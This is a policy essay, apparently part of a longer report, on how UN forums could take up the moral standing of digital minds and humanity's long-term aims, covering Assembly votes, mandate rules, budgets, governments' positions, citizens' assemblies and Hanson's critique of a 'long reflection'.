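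The Dialogue's mandate covers one question about digital minds but probably not another. If some AI systems had moral standing, governments would have to rethink human oversight, because correcting a system might harm it, and open models, because anyone could copy a mind. Human oversight and open models are both on the Dialogue's list, so its participants could reasonably ask what moral standing would mean for AI governance. But if they asked the larger question of whether humanity's future should include such minds, an opponent would say that it is outside the Dialogue's mandate, just as the legality of nuclear war was outside the WHO's.

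### Votes and the new rules on mandates

Under Article 18 of the Charter, the Assembly decides ordinary questions by a majority of those voting, and budgetary and other important questions by two thirds. Abstentions don't count as votes. If all 193 members voted, creating a new body would take 97 votes and approving its budget 129. Opponents could also try to raise the threshold for the whole proposal to two thirds by having the Assembly classify it as important, which takes only a simple majority.

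No government has a veto in the Assembly, so one government can block consensus but cannot defeat a widely supported text. The Assembly adopted a resolution on an International Wellness Day with one vote against, according to the Swiss record. A divided vote would do more harm to a deliberation on values, because the governments that lost might stay away, and the discussion needs the people who disagree.

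Supporters would also have to follow the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (resolution 80/251, 31 March 2026). In it, governments agreed to require a concept note for every new mandate and to order only the meetings and reports needed to meet a resolution's stated objectives. New mandates must include a clause on reviewing their implementation, preferably every three to five years, and, "as appropriate", a clause on when to end them. A mandate stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out, it expires, or governments change it.

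Regular review suits a discussion whose conclusions must stay open to revision. But governments want these reviews to examine "outcomes and impact", and the main outcome of a good deliberation may be that some people have changed their minds or better understand why they disagree. The organisers would have to record such changes carefully to have results to report after five years.

In the resolution, governments also agreed that all UN mandates should take into account "the needs and interests of future generations", a phrase from the Declaration. A sponsor could argue that the UN can't keep doing this without eventually asking what those interests are.

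The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 168 votes to 4. According to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026), Russia requested the vote and opposed the resolution, as did Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea. Nicaragua's delegate objected to the pace and said the text gave the Secretariat too much flexibility in reviewing mandates. Small delegations from the Pacific and the Caribbean welcomed the resolution, partly because every extra report and negotiation takes up the time of their few diplomats. An additional forum would have to be worth that time to them, though they are not hostile to long-term concerns.

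### Money

In October, Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2 percent less than the year before. The Secretariat had already lost 3,116 posts by then, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Guterres warned that savings could not make up for members that do not pay.

The shortage of cash is more serious than the cuts. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that in July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August unless governments paid more. Governments had just suspended for four years a rule that required the UN to credit them with unspent money, including money it had never received. The rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027. Ramanathan also expected that the United States would owe about $1.8 billion, more than half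 of the proposed budget for 2027, by the end of 2026 if it made no new payments.

Even so, a deliberation would be cheap by comparison. An office the size of the one planned for the Envoy would cost about a million dollars a year. Governments could afford that, but anyone who dislikes the proposal can object to its cost without mentioning its subject.

### Where the main governments stand

The United States is the firmest opponent of wider UN powers over AI. Its government voted against the Panel's members. According to Brookings, Katie Strickland, the White House adviser it sent to Geneva, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. The United States prefers its own partnerships, and 34 other countries signed its joint statement on AI opportunity at a supply-chain summit in Washington in June 2026. American diplomats could not stop the Assembly from discussing digital minds, but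 most of the companies likely to build them first are American.

China supports a central role for the UN but is also building an alternative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Experts whom Brookings consulted noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. When the Assembly adopted the mandate resolution, China's delegate said that sustainable development was the top priority of developing countries. China would therefore probably be more willing to support a larger UN role in spreading AI skills and computing power than an open discussion of what people should value.

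The European Union's 27 member states can vote, though the EU itself cannot. The EU's representative in Geneva asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. European governments seem well suited to sponsor a wider mandate because the EU already has a strategy on fairness between generations. They would probably insist that the discussion start from human rights, which is a reasonable safeguard for participants but would also rule out some answers.

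The Group of 77 has more than 130 members that can vote in the Assembly. If they all agreed, they could pass any resolution, including a budget, and nothing can pass without them. In its Geneva statement, the Group of 77, with China, called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. But it also called AI "first and foremost" a development issue, asked for full respect for national sovereignty, and said that the number of meetings should not be the measure of the Dialogue's success. With 2.2 billion people still offline, many of these governments would see a proposal on the moral standing of software as something only rich countries have time for.

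The sponsors would do better to begin with the question of who holds power over AI. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, argues in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how AI is governed. If a few companies in two countries create digital minds, everyone else will have to live with them without having had a say. This argument gives poorer countries a reason to want the discussion, even if they would rather spend the money on computers.

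### Four routes

The costs in the table are estimates, based on what the UN has spent or planned to spend on similar work.

| Route | Who decides | Formal threshold | Likely cost | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an existing mandate broadly | The Dialogue's co-chairs or the Panel's members | No vote | Almost nothing beyond planned work | The co-chairs or members themselves, under pressure from governments |
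| Initiative by the Secretary-General | The Secretary-General | No vote, if donors pay | One to a few million dollars a year | Donors, and governments that refuse to take part |
| Amend the terms of the Dialogue and the Panel | The General Assembly, at the Compact review | Simple majority, or two thirds for money; usually consensus | From very little to the cost of a small working group | Any state can deny consensus; a large bloc can defeat a vote |
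| Create a new body | The General Assembly, around the Declaration review | The same | A permanent office and regular meetings | The same, plus governments that oppose new institutions |

### Reading a mandate broadly

Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the co-chairs for 2027, could hold a session on AI systems that may have interests of their own. They would cite the "ethical" implications in paragraph 4(c) and ask what this possibility means for governing AI, because a question in that form passes the Court's test. Beforehand, the Panel could prepare a brief on the evidence about machine consciousness and on which beings different religions and philosophies consider to have moral standing. Neither the session nor the brief would need a vote or a new budget line.

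The purpose clause is an obstacle because digital minds have little to do with the Sustainable Development Goals. The co-chairs could reply that the moral standing of digital minds would affect who may build and use the most capable systems, and therefore the digital divides. This argument is a stretch, but governments tolerated several remarks in Geneva that were further from the mandate.

One such session would not widen the mandate for later co-chairs. Under the law of treaties, practice can change how people read a text only if it shows that the parties agree on the reading. In the 1996 case, the Court held that the WHO resolution asking about nuclear weapons did not show such agreement on its own, noting that members had adopted it as soon as somebody raised the question and that some had opposed it. By analogy, a session would be a poor precedent if Russia or the United States protested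 against it, while three sessions in a row without an objection would be a good one. Beginning with a modest title would therefore be wise.

### An initiative by the Secretary-General

A Secretary-General could appoint a commission on digital minds, with scientists, religious leaders and members of the public, and pay for it with donations. This would be the quickest way to start a real deliberation, because the Secretary-General alone could choose the commission's members and method and give it several years to work. The commission could also consider the larger question of whether humanity's future should include digital minds at all.

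The commission would have no mandate from governments, however. In resolution 80/251 they call decisions on mandates their "exclusive prerogative", and Guterres accepted the same principle in a UN report on the life cycle of mandates. The commission could publish its conclusions under his successor's name but could not present them as the UN's position. Governments that resented the commission could also retaliate by cutting another part of the Secretariat's budget.

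Donations from AI companies would be a particular problem for this subject. The industry has an interest in the answer being that AI systems lack moral standing, because companies would otherwise face awkward questions about selling the systems' work. A company might also welcome the opposite answer, for instance if it made its product harder to switch off. The commission would have to refuse the industry's money, rely on foundations and governments, and publish what each had given.

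Nobody yet knows who would make the appointment. The Security Council recommends one candidate to the Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. In early December 2026 the Council had not agreed on a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Candidates who need the approval of the United States, China and Russia have good reason to avoid subjects like this one. The winner will have a little more freedom to raise them, at least until seeking a second term.

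### Amending the terms at the Compact review

The UN General Assembly wrote the terms of the Dialogue and the Panel and can amend them in any session, so the Compact review is mainly a convenient occasion to do so. In paragraph 12 of resolution 79/325, the Assembly decided that it may consider the "continuation" of those terms during the review. Governments that want no change will point out that continuing the terms is different from widening them, but the paragraph does not limit the Assembly's power to widen them.

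It is less clear what happens if governments decide nothing. Governments agreed to hold the Dialogue "annually" and set no final date, so under the rule in resolution 80/251 it should continue. They named venues only for 2026 and 2027, so somebody would have to choose the next one. Some of the experts consulted by Brookings, however, thought that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session, while the Panel has three years.

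Brookings also places the review in May 2027, at the same time as the second Dialogue, but under the resolution it takes place during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. That leaves at least four months after the Dialogue for the co-chairs' "common understandings" to reach the negotiators.

Governments may settle the most important point, the scope of the Global Digital Compact review, before then. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Emrys Schoemaker (2026) of the UN University's Centre for Policy Research warns that the UN's role could depend on this procedural decision, which almost nobody is watching. Schoemaker adds that governments may make the decision before the next Secretary-General arrives. If they limit the review to how well states have carried out the Compact, there will be little room for new subjects. The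 Declaration's review narrowed in the same way during drafting.

The smallest useful amendment to the Dialogue's mandate would add a few words to paragraph 4(c), such as "including for humanity's long-term aims and the possible moral standing of AI systems". Negotiators would very likely delete the part about moral standing, because some governments would find it absurd and others would find it offensive to their religion. If "long-term aims" stayed in the text, a later co-chair could still hold the session on digital minds under that heading. A larger amendment would also remove the restriction to development goals and create a working group that meets between the yearly sessions.

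The Panel should keep its rule against recommendations, which is part of why governments trust it. It would gain more from permission to commission new research, which would let it pay for surveys and group discussions in countries where nobody has asked people what they think about digital minds.

Reopening the text is risky because opponents can propose amendments too. A government that regretted the word "ethical" could ask to remove it, and one that disliked the Dialogue could propose ending it. Supporters should first check whether they have enough votes and, if not, leave paragraph 4(c) as it is.

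### A new body in 2028

A new body would have the widest mandate, because it would not have to be about AI. It could discuss digital minds alongside related questions, such as whether people should settle other planets or merge with machines. Governments could create it by a resolution under Article 22 when they review the Declaration.

The review meeting is limited to the Declaration's implementation, so the sponsors would need to negotiate a separate resolution or an ambitious outcome document. Governments agreed only that the meeting would be held "during" the eighty-third session, which runs from September 2028 to September 2029. Tilbury expects it at the start of the session.

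The definition of future generations in the United Nations Declaration could be read to include digital minds, because it does not contain the word "human". It requires only that future generations do not exist yet and will inherit the planet, and a supporter could argue that digital minds do not exist yet and might well inherit it. Governments probably had only humans in mind, given the Declaration's commitments on families, education and health. The new body would not need to settle in advance whether the definition covers digital minds, since whether they should count among humanity's successors is a large part of what it would discuss.

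Giving AI systems legal personality would not require deciding whether they are conscious. In 1949 the International Court of Justice wrote that subjects of law need not be identical "in their nature or in the extent of their rights". It held that the UN had rights because the organisation needed them for its work, though nobody supposes that the UN can suffer. Governments could one day give AI systems legal personality for similar practical reasons.

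The sponsors would first have to write a concept note that lists the UN's existing mandates on the subject and describes the expected impact, which would be the hardest part. Jamaica is well placed to help, because its diplomats co-led both the negotiations on the Declaration and the working group that drafted the rules on mandates.

Resolution 80/251 would give a body that governments create this way some protection, because it exempts mandates that create institutions from the general search for old mandates to merge or retire, unless member states agree otherwise. The body would still have its own review every few years, so a discussion as long as Canada's twenty-year one on nuclear waste would have to survive several reviews.

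This route looks unlikely at present. Many states refused a permanent forum in 2024, when the UN had more money. One expert consulted by Brookings thought the UN's most plausible role in governing AI was to coordinate existing institutions, not to create new frameworks. A strong sponsor among developing countries could change this, but none has come forward.

### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
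| 31 December 2026 | Guterres's term ends; the Secretariat's list of inactive, duplicative or completed mandates is due |
| 30 April 2027 | Deadline for the working group on mandates to finish |
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York |
| From September 2027 | Compact review, during the eighty-second session |
| Early 2028 | European Commission's progress report on fairness between generations |
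| From September 2028 | Declaration review, during the eighty-third session |
| February 2029 | The Panel members' terms end |

Supporters could use these dates in order. A session on AI and moral standing in May 2027 would show which governments object and how strongly. If it went well, supporters could ask for the words "long-term aims" at the Compact review that autumn. Meanwhile, a commission under the new Secretary-General could test a method on a few hundred people and publish the results by mid-2028. The concept note for a new body would then contain some evidence, including the cost per participant and how many people changed their minds.

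The first of these steps is the most urgent because, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the new co-chairs were still shaping their roadmap in November 2026. A government that wants a session on digital minds in May should write to them this winter.

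## Arguments for and against the UN as convener

A government that asks the co-chairs for a session on digital minds has to believe the UN is a suitable place to hold it. A university, a church or an AI company could also invite people to discuss humanity's long-term aims, and could start next month without consulting 193 governments. The case for the UN rests mostly on its membership. Some objections concern how the UN works, while others would apply to any convener.

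### Membership and the lack of a rival

Most other international forums on AI are selective. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum with an Assembly mandate where governments and others can deliberate together on governing AI. Earlier efforts came from single countries and regions, or from groups of mostly rich countries such as the G7 and the OECD.

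Countries that build no advanced AI will have to live with its effects, and in the UN General Assembly they have the same vote as the countries that build it. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their leaders used the Assembly's high-level week in September 2026 to ask for a larger role. Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported calls to slow down the most advanced systems, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". These leaders were talking about rules and access, but they would have at least as much reason to object if a few rich countries decided what humanity should become.

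UN diplomats also have long practice in writing texts together, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015. The UN has the interpreters and meeting rooms they would need to write another.

Each possible rival to the UN has a serious disadvantage. The United States and China are building separate groups of partners. AI companies have the best technology for the job. According to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, they could use their models to put one question to hundreds of millions of people in the same week, so their chief executives may be better placed than heads of government to run a global deliberation. UN75 took a year to collect 1.2 million answers. But the companies would also choose the wording and keep the records, and some answers would cost them money.

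The Vatican has already brought people together on this subject. In October 2026 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics, invited AI researchers to Rome. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) describes a small private meeting with talks by Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Valérie Pisano, followed by an audience with Pope Leo XIV. The Church thinks centuries ahead, which few governments do. But it has firm teachings on what a person is, so people who disagree with them might not regard it as a neutral chair.

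The UN therefore has no obvious rival as a convener open to all. However, this argument concerns only who may take part, and the United States has shown little wish to. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* records that the US voiced its opposition in the Security Council the day before the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025.

### Governments speaking for their peoples

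One argument against the UN as convener is that its member governments may not represent their citizens' views on humanity's long-term values. Some governments with a vote in the General Assembly have never faced a free election. Even elected governments won office on issues such as taxes and hospitals, and hardly any voters have told them whether people should merge with machines. Each delegation also has to present a single national position, although its country's citizens may hold dozens of different views.

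One remedy is to add an assembly of ordinary people chosen by lottery. Chalaye, De Pryck and colleagues (2025) define a citizens' assembly as such a group with enough members and time to make policy proposals to public authorities. An assembly for a single country usually has 100 to 150 members.

Civil society groups held the first such assembly for the whole world in 2021, around COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains that they used NASA data to draw 100 points on the globe in a lottery weighted by population density, then looked for a community organisation near each point and recruited members there.

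The members met online for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December to discuss how humanity can address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a Knowledge and Wisdom Committee had chosen this question and prepared an information booklet. Members heard experts, discussed the evidence in small facilitated groups, and developed principles for policymakers. More than fifty people supported them, and 98 of the 100 members stayed to the end.

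The political result was modest. On 1 November, some of the assembly's members, including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, read out a declaration in Glasgow. It asked governments and people everywhere to cut emissions drastically and keep warming to 1.5°C, in line with the Paris Agreement, according to Bürgerrat's *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021). Members presented it less than four weeks into their meetings, with more than six weeks left, because the summit's dates were fixed. The organisers wanted citizens to have power "independent of institutional power", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The assembly kept that independence, but negotiators had no duty to reply to it.

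A successor came closer to the official process. In November 2025 Brazil, as president of the COP30 climate summit, launched a Citizens' Track to connect local assemblies to a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) promised citizens "a direct, formal role" in climate policy. The permanent assembly first met on 17 January 2026. DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) notes that world leaders celebrated the General Assembly's eightieth birthday that same day, in the London hall where it had first convened.

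The organisers had planned for 300 members, according to Democracy Without Borders, but 105 took part, from more than 60 countries. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that community organisations near each point on the map had to find five to ten candidates, and an algorithm then picked one from each place so that the whole group resembled the world's population in age, gender and education. The organisers paid the members for their time. By mid-March the members had worked out 22 "calls to action" on food and climate. Supporters presented these in June to a respectable audience of policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week, which is not a negotiation between governments.

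Both assemblies discussed how to reach a goal that the organisers had already written into the question. In 2026 members considered how to change the food system "so everyone has enough to nourish themselves" while tackling climate change, aims that hardly anyone opposes. The method could still suit long-term values. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, members worked through three stages: where are we now, where do we want to go, and how do we get there. A deliberation on humanity's aims could spend most of its time on the second stage.

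The assembly's small size is a bigger problem. The world assembly had 105 people, no more than a national one, and about two thirds of the UN's member states had nobody in it. Suppose 1 percent of humanity, some eighty million people, share a faith with its own teaching on what the future is for. A purely random draw of 105 people would include none of them about one time in three. Governments and religious bodies would notice such a gap, so a lottery works better alongside them than in their place. Assembly members can also take the discussion home, as Anna Mbabazi did when she held a meeting in her village in Uganda.

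The UN would not need to build any of this itself. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed several designs for public deliberation on AI, including a small expert group with money to commission discussions from existing assemblies. The permanent assembly was planning to discuss AI later in 2026. Connected by Data also runs the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put such assemblies at the centre of international AI governance. The campaign sent its recommendations to the Dialogue in July, and in September it was still designing a toolkit for local organisers.

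Official status could make members from repressive countries afraid to contradict their governments in a UN meeting. The organisers could let such members speak anonymously. They should also keep governments out of the selection, because some would try to put forward citizens who share their views.

### What an agreed text leaves out

A text that every government has to accept tends to leave out the subjects they disagree on most. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij calls this the central tension of any universal process, because inclusiveness makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator".

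A statement on behalf of more than 130 governments can include only what none of them strongly opposes. The first Dialogue, in Geneva, provides an example. EJIL: Talk! compared governments' statements and found that the one from the Group of 77 and China never mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay delivered that statement, but in its own national statement it asked for AI grounded in international human rights law, as Australia and the EU did. Uruguay presumably held the same view when it delivered both.

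The co-chairs nevertheless listed human rights among their four areas of "emerging convergence", so the list does not show that governments disagree about the subject. According to the blog, governments did agree on universal access to AI. A deliberation on long-term values that worked in the same way might take several years to reach agreement only on similarly uncontroversial goals.

Participants could agree on an account of their disagreement instead. On digital minds, they might write that some think only living beings can matter morally, others think any mind able to suffer matters, and others don't believe the question has an answer. Each group would give its reasons and say what might change its mind. They might still all agree that nobody should create a billion such minds before people know more. Such an account would be far more useful than a sentence about "human-centred" technology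 that each group could interpret to suit itself.

The UN has some experience of recording disagreement. Judges of the International Court of Justice publish dissenting opinions, and members of the Panel could have recorded a disagreement in its first report. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed with eight abstentions. Citizens' assemblies are more ambivalent about disagreement. The Global Citizens' Assembly tells prospective members that it does not aim for "forced consensus", but it also reports with some pride that members questioned and challenged one another until they reached consensus.

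Recording disagreement is slower than it sounds. Governments in Bonn argued late into the night about how to describe degrowth, even though nobody was asking them to support it. Delegates may also find it harder to abandon a position that is on the record, so it would be better to record the arguments without names. Even a good account of a disagreement does not settle it, so someone would still have to choose if an AI company had to decide next week whether to delete a system that may be conscious.

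### Are the values already agreed?

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told the researchers at the Vatican that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lack institutions, especially international ones, able to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, and thought this was perhaps the most urgent challenge (Leo XIV, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants at the first Dialogue also wanted a shift "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation". Human rights lawyers can add that governments have spent almost eighty years writing down what they owe to people, and that another discussion would give them an excuse not to deliver it.

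Governments don't need a worldwide deliberation to recognize most of the harms they discuss today, such as chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves.

The pope's speech also shows the limits of agreement. He said that the decisive question is what purpose AI should serve, and then took a side on one of the most disputed long-term questions, whether machines can be persons. In his view they are only tools, because they have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He acknowledged that some people propose giving them rights or legal personality, but warned that this could hide the responsibility of the humans behind them. That worry is a strong argument against legal personality for today's systems. It is weaker as a permanent answer, because it depends on no machine ever feeling anything, which people dispute for both scientific and religious reasons.

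Human rights law does not resolve this. The Universal Declaration, adopted in 1948, is about "all human beings" and had no need to address minds that run on computers. It also gives no guidance on whether people should settle other planets or redesign their descendants. Lawyers could extend existing principles to these cases by analogy, but to choose an analogy they would have to answer the moral question that the law was supposed to settle. For example, they would have to decide whether a digital mind is most like a person, an animal, a company or a book.

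Calling such questions open is risky, because a government that dislikes free speech or equality for women could use a discussion of humanity's values to suggest that those are open questions too. A convener could reduce this risk by limiting the agenda to questions that existing treaties do not address, and by guaranteeing participants' rights throughout. Some questions would still be hard to classify, such as whether the right to found a family includes a right to design one's children.

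### Hanson's warning

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that nobody should convene a long reflection, however fairly. Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls it "a spectacularly bad idea". He argues that irreversible change is normal, because millions of people make small choices that influence one another, and within a few decades the world is so different that going back would be enormously expensive. Stopping this for centuries while philosophers talked would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve to be called world government.

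People living through the pause would also get used to a static world in which everyone discusses values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, such as the large supermajorities Ord suggested as a protection against rash action, a small group could block the decision, and the reflection might go on forever.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson compares areas of life that a single organisation governs with areas where many compete, and proposes three criteria for judging governance: preference, effectiveness and adaptiveness. A worldwide reflection would be most vulnerable on adaptiveness. If one country adopts a foolish idea about how to live, its neighbours can see the results and avoid it, but nobody would be outside a single global process to do the same.

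One reader, in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, replied that the disagreement is really about values. Hanson is not trying to make the future good by present standards. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world of copied human minds that would contain little of what people care about now, and he does not consider that world a disaster. This may explain why he fears uncontrolled change less than Ord does, but it does not answer his argument, because someone who wants to preserve present values can also fear a world government.

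A better answer is that the UN can convene a discussion but cannot enforce its result. It cannot stop anyone from launching a spacecraft or training an AI system. Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a long reflection with a compulsory pause, but much weaker against a discussion held while the world carries on as before.

Under the weaker version, an AI company or a government could take an irreversible step while the participants were still talking. Some restraint may be possible without a world government, however. Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the race to build advanced AI to a stag hunt, from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would prefer a share of the stag to a hare, but will chase a passing hare if he doubts the others. The hunters need good reason to trust one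 another, but they do not need a ruler. Landemore and Tang argue that for AI this would take inspections and a witness whom all sides believe, and they propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Their argument is more plausible for a few companies and two governments over a few years than for everyone on Earth over centuries, which was the case Hanson considered.

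Even a discussion without enforcement power could encourage conformity. An AI company under pressure to explain whose values its models reflect might find it convenient to adopt the conclusions of a UN deliberation. More than a billion people would then hear those conclusions from its models every week, even though no government had imposed them. The participants could make this less likely by publishing several conclusions, with the reasons for each, and setting a date to reconsider them all. It would also help if the UN did not try to be the only convener. If the Vatican, China and a dozen other states held their own deliberations, they would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones.

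### Two calendars

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second Dialogue takes place ten months before that date. The Compact review could come before or after it, and the Declaration review will begin at least six months after it. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, about five years' worth of progress would happen in those six months.

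OpenAI may miss its target, and the companies may slow down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies should improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. But Landemore and Tang doubt that the two executives' agreement can stop the race, because Washington and Beijing each fear that holding back would give the other an advantage. The UN would be unwise to plan on having extra time.

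A citizens' assembly can work faster than governments. The organisers of the 2026 assembly drew map locations by lottery in September 2025 and presented results nine months later, in June. If someone held a lottery for an assembly on long-term values in January 2027, its members could report by October, as the Compact review was starting and five months before OpenAI's date. This schedule is realistic, but the money and the question would have to be ready almost at once, which is optimistic.

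Such an assembly could not get far with a long reflection, but it could still be useful in an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes how an assembly could meet in advance to set limits on what officials may do when they have no time to consult anyone. For example, members might decide that if there were good evidence that a widely used AI system could suffer, a regulator should order its developer to stop making copies but keep the existing ones until a second assembly has met. That advice would greatly help a regulator with a week to act, even if the members never agreed on whether machines can have moral standing.

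An early discussion can also do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world citizens' assembly on the climate in the early 1970s. Its members would probably have concluded that air pollution was important and that climate change was a problem for the distant future. Politicians could then have cited this for decades as humanity's considered view. The post suggests that most assemblies today would probably not raise the safety of advanced AI unprompted, and that the first global deliberation on AI might also be the last.

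This is a good reason to be careful about what a first assembly announces, but a weaker reason to wait, since the companies will make many of the same choices in the meantime with less advice. The assembly of the 1970s would have done little damage if everyone had known that another would meet in 1980 to check its conclusions against new evidence. A convener in 2027 should therefore set a date and secure funding for the second meeting before the first begins.
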